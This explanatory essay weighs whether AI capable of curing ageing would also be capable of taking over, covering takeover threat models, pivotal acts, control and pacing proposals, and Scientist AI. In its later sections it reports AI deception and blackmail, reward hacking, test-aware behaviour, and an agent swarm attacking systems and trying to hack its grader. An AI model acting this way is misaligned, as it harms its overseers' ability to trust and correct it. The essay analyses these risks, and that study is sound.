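# Does AI that can deliver radical benefits also make it cheap to disempower humanity?

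## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Many people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to bring larger benefits than any earlier technology, including lives many times longer than today's, human minds running on computers, and material plenty for everyone. Many also fear that AI systems could permanently take control of the world from humans. Often the same person holds both views. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build advanced AI, had already written an essay praising its benefits when he published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. The new essay describes the dangers of the same AI and repeats the earlier essay's definition of it word for word.

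The question is whether an AI that can cure ageing can also take control of the world. If it can, people will have to live alongside an AI able to overpower them before they get the cure. If the cure requires less advanced or different abilities than a takeover, people might get it before AI becomes that dangerous. Some writers think one level of AI brings both, some think more limited AI can deliver the benefits first, and some think the danger comes first but that moving fast may be worth it anyway. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from words such as "disempower", "capability" and "cheap", each of which can mean several things.

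### The three benefits

Radical life extension means healthy life far beyond today's limits, rather than a few more years of old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates how long people might live. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, life expectancy would be 1 divided by 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. People would still die, mostly from accidents and other outside causes. Bostrom considers the figure conservative because superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain) might reduce those deaths too.

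Mind uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person's mind on a computer. Bostrom treats it as a more radical possibility than rejuvenation, since someone with regular backup copies could live vastly longer than 1,400 years. Not every upload is clearly a benefit. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, counts an upload as a death if the person did not agree to it and would not accept it on reflection.

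Material abundance means plenty for everyone, so enormous output in the hands of a few owners would not qualify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, sets the standard at everyone having a way of life that today's billionaires would envy.

### What it would mean to disempower humanity

Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. Takeover is the narrower case in which AI systems seize control rather than being given it by people.

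Humans need not become weak if AI systems become enormously powerful. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, shows that inferring one from the other confuses two kinds of power. "Power over" someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not do. "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power over others can be harmless, as when a coach decides a team's training with the players' consent and for their good. Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate. Domination always has a loser, but someone can gain power to do things without anyone else losing out. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and so gains power to do things, and the patients gain it too.

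Similarly, an AI that could cure ageing would have a great deal of power to do things, but we couldn't infer from that alone how much power it would have over people. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, is also about power to do things. So we need a further step to conclude that capable AI would leave humans powerless, and Bales offers two possibilities. AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or stop them interfering. Or the systems might use up things people need, such as land, energy and raw materials, without trying to control anybody. The second could happen even if humans posed no threat and had nothing to offer. Bales's distinction therefore rules out one bad argument for expecting disempowerment, but not these better ones.

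Bales also names two harms besides domination. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build decent lives, such as the ability to find food and shelter or form relationships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. One can happen without the other. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy for a civilisation of their own. People there might live very well, but they would have a say in almost nothing that happened. Bales leaves it partly open whether this counts as disempowerment.

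Humanity could be disempowered without going extinct. Redwood Research's essay estimates the chance of literal human extinction at only about 25 per cent even if misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from those its developers intended) has already seized effectively all power, though it presents this figure as a rough guess. In many of the other outcomes, people survive but have no control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a likely future is one in which people live well on a tiny share of the available resources and can never get more. People can also lose influence gradually, without any seizure of power, by handing one decision after another to AI systems.

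These outcomes differ in whether people receive the benefits. If humanity goes extinct, no one does. But a person could live for 1,400 years under the rule of AI systems, having received radical life extension in full and lost control of the future. Evidence that AI will deliver the benefits is therefore not evidence that humans will stay in charge.

### Why capability is not one number

What people call the level of AI needed for a cure or a takeover can include many different properties. Amodei defines "powerful AI", which he summarizes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use every tool that a person working remotely can use, and it carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies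 run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and they can work separately or together.

A definition can require all of this at once, but AI need not develop it all at once, because at least five things can advance separately: skill at a given task, breadth across tasks, autonomy, the number of copies, and physical reach. AI that predicts the structure of proteins, one of Bales's examples, has superhuman skill and almost no breadth. The number of copies can also grow without any gain in skill. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the efficiency of running a model of given ability grows about 10-fold, so the number of equally able AIs could grow about 25-fold a year. The central argument of Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* is that AI no better than a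 human could still defeat humanity if it came to rival human civilisation in population and resources.

Physical reach is harder to classify. Curing ageing requires running experiments and treating patients, so an AI without a body would need people or machines to do that work. Amodei doubts that lacking a body offers much protection against takeover, because an AI could use existing machines or build new ones, and many people already act on behalf of others they have never met.

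AI systems' skills are also uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged". In February 2026, these systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides general intelligence into ten domains and warns that a system can look more general than it is by using its strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also identifies ten faculties, but says researchers do not yet know what a weakness in any one of them would mean in real use.

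There is good evidence on the other side. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores that 179 AI models had achieved on 38 standard tests, and tried to explain them with a single capability number for each model. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. For tests with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted on average for about 81 per cent of the variation. The misses had a pattern: Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. Ho and colleagues say plainly that one number cannot fully describe a model, but one number got them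 a long way.

If most skills rise together, an AI that is good enough at biology to deliver the benefits will probably be good at strategy and hacking too, which should worry anyone who hopes for a long gap between the benefits and the danger. But the tests behind this result lean towards mathematics and reasoning, the models are mostly general-purpose ones that companies trained in similar ways, and a benchmark score doesn't measure how many copies are running or what machinery they control. A system built only for biology could differ greatly from this pattern.

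It is better to treat a cure for ageing and an AI takeover as separate goals whose requirements overlap to an unknown extent. The requirements for a takeover are less certain. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree on what combination or level of capabilities an AI would need to escape human control.

### Two senses of "cheap"

An AI may be able to take control with little effort, time or risk of failure. It may also be able to leave humans alive afterwards without giving up much in resources, time or security. Both can be called "cheap", but the first makes human survival less likely and the second makes it more likely.

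An AI could be able to take control without being able to do so cheaply, meaning by many different routes and with almost no risk. Amodei thinks that a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, which still leaves a real chance of losing.

Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would take well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. It also points out that killing large numbers of people might help an AI to win or keep control. Sparing them could therefore take almost no resources but still make the AI less secure. That danger is small if the AI wins easily and considerable if it barely wins. Even if sparing people takes almost nothing, the AI still needs some reason to do it. Without one, Redwood Research expects everyone to die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. People whom an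 AI spares have still lost control of their future, however little the AI gave up to spare them.

### Which comes first

A benefit can be possible long before anyone has it. Between the day on which AI can produce a treatment and the day on which patients receive it come trials, approval, manufacture and distribution. Call this the delivery time. AI may shorten it, but not evenly: *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where researchers have to wait for slow experiments. A benefit comes before the danger only if

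P + D < T

where P is the date at which AI can produce the benefit, D is the delivery time, and T is the date at which AI could take control.

In a hypothetical case, AI becomes able to design a working treatment for ageing in 2031 and to take control in 2036. Patients would receive the treatment in 2034 if delivery took three years, but in 2040, four years after the danger arrives, if it took nine. An argument that AI will be able to cure ageing before it can take over the world is therefore incomplete without an estimate of the delivery time.

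T depends on the most dangerous AI anywhere, which may not be the AI that designed the treatment, so T can come before the treatment is delivered even if the medical system is perfectly safe. People can also delay T through better security and closer monitoring, without any change in the AI. The delivery date is imprecise too, since the first patients may receive a treatment many years before the last.

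### Being able to and choosing to

The test uses the date at which AI *could* take control, and an AI that could do so might never try. In the invented case, humans may well still run the world when patients receive their treatment in 2040, but from 2036 their control depends on AI not trying to take it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a closely related condition "global vulnerability" in the second essay of a series on the alignment problem (the problem of building superintelligent AI without losing control of it). In that condition, humanity keeps its power only because AI systems do not choose to seize it, or because active efforts to restrict their options succeed.

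Carlsmith lists what has to be true before an AI would try to seize power. It must make plans and act on them, and the plans it considers must include seizing power. It must care about results in the world over a period long enough for power to be useful. And the attempt must look better to it, all things considered, than the best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates the last condition with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has roughly even odds of getting away with it and would have to spend the rest of her life in hiding. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Many people in her position would stay honest, partly for reasons other than the risk of getting caught.

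Amodei also regards the choice as the central question, and rejects both simple answers to it. The first is that AI will do only what its makers train it to do, but Amodei replies that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and other behaviour nobody wanted. The second is that training inevitably produces a drive for power. Amodei considers this a vague argument that people have mistaken for a proof.

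But ability affects choice. If the employee had a method that could not fail and many ways of carrying it out, she would not have to fear getting caught, and her scruples would count for less because she could pick whichever way offended them least. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI that could take over very easily would need only a slight preference for having the world over not having it. Human safety therefore depends more on what the AI wants as takeover becomes easier.

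## The view that one level of AI brings both the benefits and the danger

The simplest view is that the benefits and the danger arrive together, because the AI that could cure ageing is the same AI that could take over the world. Amodei (2026) argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI captures "the incredible power of cognition", which can do great good and great ill, as the human mind can.

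Amodei makes the case in more detail in his two best-known essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that once powerful AI, as he defines it, exists, biology should make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. In his January 2026 essay, he gives the same AI a fairly good shot at taking over the world. He asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in about 2027, and expects that a competent adviser would call it perhaps the most serious security threat ever.

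### What each property is good for

Every property in the definition has a use in medicine and a use in a takeover.

| Property of powerful AI | Use in medicine | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Biology, chemistry, engineering | Hacking, weapons research, statecraft |
| Has every tool of a person working remotely | Ordering materials, directing laboratory staff | Breaking into computers, paying or manipulating people |
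| Works for days or weeks without supervision | Running a long series of experiments | Carrying out a long plan that nobody checks |
| Controls machines through a computer | Automated laboratories | Vehicles, robots and factories |
| Runs as millions of fast copies | Pursuing many discoveries at once | Acting in many places before people can respond |
| Copies can work together | Large research projects | Coordinated attacks |

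Only in the first row are the skills needed for the benefits easy to separate from those needed to disempower humanity, since medical research doesn't require statecraft and conquest requires little medicine. The other rows describe general means of getting things done, which Bales calls "power to".

An AI that only analysed data would be much less dangerous, but Amodei doubts that it would transform medicine. He argues in his 2024 essay that the gain comes from a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. If he is right, the autonomy, numbers and physical reach that make AI medically useful are also much of what makes it dangerous.

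This is a strong reason to expect the two thresholds to lie close together, but using the same definition of powerful AI for both does not prove that they coincide. Amodei argues that such AI would be enough for both the benefits and a takeover, without arguing that either requires AI that capable. Less capable AI might be enough to cure ageing or to take over.

### The benefits arrive inside the dangerous period

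Suppose that powerful AI arrives in 2028. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that it was likely to come if AI kept improving with computing power for another year or two, as it has for a decade. On the 2024 estimate, the compressed century of medicine would then be complete between 2033 and 2038. It would include doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years, but probably not mind uploading, which Amodei expects to take longer. In the test P + D < T, T would be 2028 and P + D at least 2033, so the benefits would fail the test by at least five years. Some treatments would come sooner, since Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get through testing and approval in about a year. But treatments for ageing would be unusually slow to test, because ageing takes decades.

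A takeover could take time too. Amodei says in the 2024 essay that even a country of geniuses would run into limits, such as the speed of experiments and machinery, missing data, and human laws and habits. Several of these would also slow an AI that was trying to seize power, especially if it had to build robots first. They would probably slow it less, because it wouldn't have to wait for clinical trials as a law-abiding AI would, and it could do much of its work on computers. Amodei leaves this case out of the 2024 essay, saying that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". If the same level of AI makes both possible, the benefits would come first only if a takeover took longer than the cure, and neither essay gives a reason to expect that.

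AI would also keep improving during those years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that a country of geniuses would quickly improve itself, solve robotics and develop other new technologies, so asking how humanity would coexist with it for several years, as if it stayed the same, is mostly the wrong question. Amodei's later *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) lends this some support. It reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.

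More intelligence might also speed up the cure, but only to a point. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of biology into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and living things take time to grow. So AI that keeps improving past the threshold could make a takeover much easier while bringing the cure only a little sooner.

The length of the wait matters because risk accumulates. If the chance of a successful takeover were r in each year, the chance of getting through n years without one would be

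(1 − r)ⁿ

If r were 1 per cent, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years. At 3 per cent, the chance would fall to about 74 per cent. These rates are invented, and r might change from year to year. Amodei objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In this view, the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong.

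### Yudkowsky's argument that decisive ability is lethal ability

Amodei's case depends on one particular definition of AI. A more general argument comes from one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that any AI able to change the world's situation decisively is also able to kill everyone. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least the breadth of human ability.)

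Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to do the same. He argues that building a weak and harmless AI is therefore not enough, because somebody else will build a dangerous one. Someone has to use AI for a "pivotal act" that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power a real pivotal act would take.

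Yudkowsky then argues that no weak AI could perform such an act. If there were an easy way to stop every other developer, people could use it today. An AI that succeeded would have to do things its owners could not work out themselves, against rivals about as capable as those owners.

The last premise is that skills carry over from one task to another. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because what it learns from driving one works on the other. In the same way, an AI that could hunt down every GPU on Earth could turn those abilities on people. Yudkowsky concludes that even a safe AI would have "the capability to kill everybody", and would be safe only because its designers had made it not use that capability. The essay compares such an AI to the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while people maintain the features that stop it melting down.

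The fact that people cannot control the world's AI chips today may not mean that only overpowering AI could. Political disagreement is partly what stops them, and a treaty would not require superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that even if all the powerful developers held back, they would only gain time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. Amodei thinks the extra time is worth having, and proposes to gain it by putting independent evaluators inside AI companies and seeking agreements among companies and then among governments.

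AI could also become able to kill everyone some time before it could take control. Yudkowsky writes that losing to a very capable AI could look like everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. The research group AI Impacts answers that an AI that did this to a society like today's would probably doom itself as well, because it would still need the electricity, chips and repairs that people now provide. Yudkowsky's scenario allows for this, since the AI first builds microscopic machines that let it do without human industry. An AI that could kill everyone but still depended on human industry would have a reason to wait if it wanted to survive. An AI with stranger motives, or a person using an obedient AI as a weapon, might not wait.

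The main difficulty with using *AGI Ruin* to decide whether the benefits or the danger would come first is that a cure for ageing is not a pivotal act, because it would not stop anyone from building more powerful AI. The paper therefore does not show that an AI able to cure ageing could kill everyone. It does give a reason to expect little time between the benefits and the danger, because if one developer builds a safe medical AI, others will soon build something stronger.

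### Does ability in one field bring ability in the others?

Yudkowsky and Amodei both discuss AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and says they have spoken up less since AlphaFold 2. Amodei also takes AlphaFold as evidence of what AI can do in biology, but calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Its narrowness is a problem for the comparison with red and blue cars, since AlphaFold cannot hack a computer or persuade anyone of anything.

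The comparison to driving red and blue cars works best for tasks that draw on the same knowledge. An AI that can design a protein to treat a disease can probably design one that causes harm. But designing proteins and running a military campaign have much less in common than the two kinds of driving do. Yudkowsky's own scenario needs an AI that can both do chemistry and persuade a stranger to mix the ingredients.

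*AGI Ruin* contains a better argument for breadth. Developers can let an AI practise a task millions of times only if it can fail without serious consequences. A million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, and people would notice after one failed attempt at burning all GPUs. To succeed at such a task, an AI would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere to a new situation, and an ability that transfers that far is unlikely to be limited to one field. Ho and colleagues found that a single number explains most of the differences in models' test scores, which also suggests breadth, at least in general-purpose models.

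Amodei defines powerful AI as broadly capable, so the argument adds little to his case. It matters more for AI that falls short of his definition. If a cure for ageing requires leaps into the unknown like those Yudkowsky describes, an AI that finds the cure will probably be broadly capable and dangerous. If researchers can find it through many smaller discoveries, each made with its own specialised tool, the argument is much weaker.

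### Whether AI would choose to take over

Yudkowsky and Amodei mostly agree about what such an AI would be able to do. Yudkowsky thinks a safe AI would be able to kill everyone but would not do it, and Amodei's company is trying to build that kind of AI. The two disagree about whether anyone can build it with present methods.

Yudkowsky thinks safe superintelligence is possible in principle, and that researchers could probably build it in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he argues that they have to succeed on the first attempt that matters, because they can't learn from their failures, as engineers normally do, if a failure kills everyone. Developers also can't train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so it has to learn good behaviour in safe conditions and keep to it in dangerous ones, where it has new options. Some faults,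 such as behaving well in order to deceive developers, may not appear until then.

Amodei rejects the idea that AI will inevitably seek power, citing how models learn. They first pick up a range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from a vast amount of human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than give the model a single new goal. It can also teach a model how to go about its tasks, so that the model does not simply work out for itself that power would be useful. In Amodei's view, the standard argument that AI will seek power assumes an AI that pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency.

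Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the complaint about a single goal is a misunderstanding. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave just like one that wanted only paperclips, and the example with one goal is easier to explain. This answers that complaint but not the point about teaching a model how to act, since a person with a hundred ambitions may still refuse to lie for any of them. Mowshowitz does address that point. He argues that an AI guided by virtues or rules would also see good reasons to become more powerful, and that the messy psychology of today's models will disappear as they become more capable. His argument is a prediction about AI that does not yet exist, and Amodei's evidence is also limited because it comes from models much weaker than the ones in dispute.

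Amodei does not expect the choice to turn out well on its own either. He thinks some of the unwanted behaviour that models develop could be persistent and destructive, and that we can see this risk without knowing in advance which behaviour will cause trouble. For example, an AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat in training environments that made cheating possible. Claude cheated anyway, and then began behaving destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help researchers understand the environments. Amodei can fairly take this as a sign that such faults can be fixed, but the researchers fixed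 this one after watching it happen, and Yudkowsky says they will not be able to do that with an AI that can kill everyone.

Amodei concedes that hidden faults seem especially likely to emerge as AI goes from less to more powerful than humans, because it can then do many new things, including hiding what it does. Tests may not catch these faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that Anthropic was testing it, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered it to believe that nobody was testing it. Looking inside the models could help, but Olson (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei admits researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens there.

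Amodei's position also shifted during 2026. In the January essay, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September, Amodei was writing that companies must slow down, partly because of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei believes a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent studying today's models could greatly reduce the danger. If Yudkowsky is right, the extra time would help much less, because the worst faults may not exist yet in those models.

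The delays offered so far are much shorter than a year. In November, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones, and Amodei proposed that regulators require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that Anthropic's promise adds 84 days if AI is six generations away from escaping control, and argues that the company should stop instead.

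## The view that narrower AI can deliver the benefits first

If curing ageing requires powerful AI, then stopping the development of such AI, as Häggström wants, would also delay the cure. Several writers think humanity can avoid much of this delay, because AI that lacks some of the properties in Amodei's definition could still deliver most of the benefits and would not be able to take over.

Some proponents of this view would build narrow AI, which does one kind of work, such as predicting the effects of drugs. Others would allow AI with knowledge of every subject, provided that it has no goals and takes no actions of its own.

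### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality (breadth, including tasks that nobody trained the system to do) and intelligence (skill at the tasks). He points out that only humans currently combine all three at a high level. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and to stop developers from combining the three properties in one AI unless they can guarantee that it will be safe and controllable.

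Most AI that lacks at least one of the three properties could go ahead as "Tool AI". AlphaFold, for example, is strong only in intelligence, which Aguirre judges by how well a narrow system performs in its own field. The rules would be stricter for systems with more of the properties. Developers of the more advanced systems would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

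| Strong properties | Aguirre's examples | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | AlphaFold (intelligence), GPT-4 (generality) | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | MuZero, a game-playing system (generality and intelligence) | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| All three | | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk, and an off-switch nobody can remove |

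Officials could argue for years about whether a system is autonomous or general, so Aguirre adds two limits that they could measure. Aguirre would ban training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (a FLOP is one addition or multiplication) and running a connected AI system at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The training limit was higher than anything companies had used by March 2025, and about 50 times Aguirre's figure for GPT-4. AlphaFold took about one 100,000th as much computation as GPT-4, so the training limit is about five million times what AlphaFold needed.

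The speed limit restricts how many copies of a model can work together. Aguirre estimates, very roughly, that a language model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person. A million copies working together at ten times human speed would need at least 10²² FLOP per second, a hundred times the limit. Amodei's country of geniuses would be illegal on these figures, although people could still run many smaller systems separately.

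Aguirre also proposes making anyone who builds AI with all three properties liable for the harm it does, whether or not they are at fault. Executives could face prosecution in the worst cases. Developers who could show that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would face only ordinary liability. Aguirre hopes these rules would steer companies towards building tools before regulation, which is slower, takes effect.

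In reply to the idea of a million digital geniuses, Aguirre writes that we already have "millions of humans whose genius AI can help bring out". He thinks we "may lose surprisingly little" by giving them better tools instead. But he concedes that immortality and a cure for every disease would take longer, and that this is a real drawback. Much of the case depends on the length of that delay, which could be five years or fifty.

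More importantly, he also concedes that pushing one of the three properties very far tends to raise the others, and that it may be especially hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, the safe region is smaller than it looks. AI like AlphaFold is well inside it, but a system that knows all of medicine and can reason like the best researchers would be close to the edge.

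### Medicine without general AI

The writer Karl von Wendt (2023), in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, prefers AI that stays far from that edge. He argues that every technology so far has served fairly particular purposes. Cars can't fly and planes are no use for getting to the supermarket, but together such machines have made a world that would look magical to someone from the 17th century. He thinks many specialised AIs, working with each other and with people, "could achieve almost anything for us", including cures for most diseases and longer lives.

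Von Wendt thinks these systems are safe because a system like AlphaFold does not need a model of the world that includes itself. Without such a model, it cannot work out that staying switched on or gaining power would help it. He regards such aims as side effects of general intelligence, but accepts that someone could train them into a specialised system, such as a military one.

This is a good argument about AlphaFold, but it weakens as the task gets broader. An AI that planned a research programme on ageing would have to know about laboratories, budgets, regulators and its own part in the work. Von Wendt recognises a related danger, that narrow AIs could interact to form something like a general AI, with aims that none of them had alone. Aguirre is more optimistic about such combinations. He thinks developers could keep control of a general and capable system by building it out of limited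 parts whose work people can follow.

Neither of them believes that tools would equal superintelligence. Von Wendt says that a network of narrow AIs would be no match for a self-improving general AI, and that it might take more work and money to build. But he claims it could still make the world much better than it is now, and better than general AI could make it before becoming uncontrollable.

Yudkowsky also supports narrow medical AI, which is consistent with *AGI Ruin* because a cure is not a pivotal act. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he and Nate Soares say that work on gene therapy, cancer vaccines and other treatments can continue without superintelligence, and that narrow AI can speed it up. They recommend brain preservation for people who would die too soon. They argue that sick people have a better chance this way, because a superintelligence built in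 a hurry would kill them along with everyone else.

That comparison relies on Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal. Someone who thought the danger was small could accept everything they say about gene therapy and still want the faster route. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim less for narrow AI than von Wendt does. They say only that it can help medical research.

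### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would keep AI broad but remove its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe an agent as having intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and could only estimate probabilities.

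The system would have two parts. The first, a world model, generates competing theories of what caused the data and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. The second answers questions by averaging over those theories to get the probability of each possible answer. Because the data and the theories determine a single correct probability, the AI can't choose an answer for the effect it will have on people. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

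To use it for research, scientists would give it their data and ask which experiment would best distinguish between the theories. The value of an experiment is the uncertainty it can be expected to remove:

information gain = H(theories) − E[H(theories | result)]

Here H measures uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the possible results. Suppose two explanations of why a drug makes mice live longer are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. An experiment removes the whole bit if the explanations predict opposite results and the measurement is reliable, but it has no value if they predict the same result. People carry out the experiment, add the result to the data and ask again.

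A hidden goal might still arise during training. Bengio and colleagues reply that the preference for simple theories makes this less likely. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so even ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely, and a plan for taking over would need many more. They add that the question needs more research and that nobody has yet shown these methods working at the size of today's leading models.

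*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts part of the argument into mathematics. It requires that training never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. A dangerous system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would search for such a system. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system if several assumptions hold, including that such systems are rare among the possible ones. The proof covers only hidden goals in the AI, not deliberate misuse by people or errors caused by too little data or computing power.

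Scientist AI is still a plan. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 with $40 million from donors, expects to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. These products will first check what other companies' AI agents are about to do and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm. LawZero (2025) also expects the approach to help with drug discovery, but its first product would make agents safer to use rather than replace them in the laboratory.

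### Two real cases

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best evidence that a narrow tool can do important science. Biologists had spent decades working out the structures of proteins one at a time. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, and the company has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold did this work without being able to make plans or use a computer as a person does.

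But AlphaFold, by predicting a protein's shape, speeds up only one step in developing a treatment. Researchers still have to find out which protein matters in a disease, find a molecule that changes what it does, and test that molecule in animals and people. To cure ageing with narrow AI, they would need good tools for many of these other steps as well. AlphaFold also had the unusual advantages of a well-defined problem and many structures from earlier laboratory work to learn from, whereas an AI built to cure ageing would have no comparable collection of successful cures.

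Anthropic's newest models separate helpful from harmful uses in a different way. Anthropic (2026) explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that the two models, released in November, are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organisations that work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for it.

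Biomedical researchers presumably have to apply because their questions resemble those of someone trying to make a weapon. Someone developing a vaccine and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous both need to know how it infects cells and avoids the immune system. Safeguards strict enough to stop the weapon maker will sometimes hinder the vaccine developer. Anthropic deals with this by screening users, because the same knowledge serves both purposes.

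A developer can give the medical use to some people and keep the harmful use from most others, even when one model is capable of both. Restricting access helps against criminals but does much less to prevent an AI takeover, because a misaligned model would have the same abilities whoever was allowed to use it. It also depends on Anthropic vetting people well and protecting the model from theft, whereas AlphaFold could not seize power even if it were stolen. Aguirre warns that once a model is openly available, people can usually remove its safety measures.

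The most capable AI now offered to medical researchers is general, and its developer, Anthropic, relies on permissions to keep the uses apart. This does not prove that the abilities are inseparable, because Anthropic set out to build a general model. A company that set out to build a biological one might have produced something much more like AlphaFold.

### Whether research needs an agent

Amodei's "virtual biologist" would design experiments and direct them, while Scientist AI would only design them. Bengio and colleagues think that is enough, because people can run the experiments. They also say that most research stays within one field, so specialised AI might be sufficient "for now".

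Leaving people in charge of biomedical research may lose little time. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, compares biology with mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed solution almost instantly and at almost no cost, so AI can try huge numbers of them. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it often gives only part of the answer. If an experiment takes three months, a scientist who spends a day deciding whether to run it adds little to the wait. The delay would matter more if AI were directing thousands of experiments at once and each needed a human decision.

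Zitnik's own design leaves that decision to scientists, while the AI revises its hypotheses as results come in. This looks like Bengio's division of labour, but Zitnik also wants AI that reasons over days to months and learns from the results of tests. Whether that makes it an agent depends on how it learns. Scientist AI would treat a failed experiment as evidence about the world. Another method is to count the failure as a bad score for the AI that proposed the experiment, so that training pushes the AI towards whatever gets good scores. Training on scores may be easier to build with existing techniques, but Bengio's group wants to avoid it.

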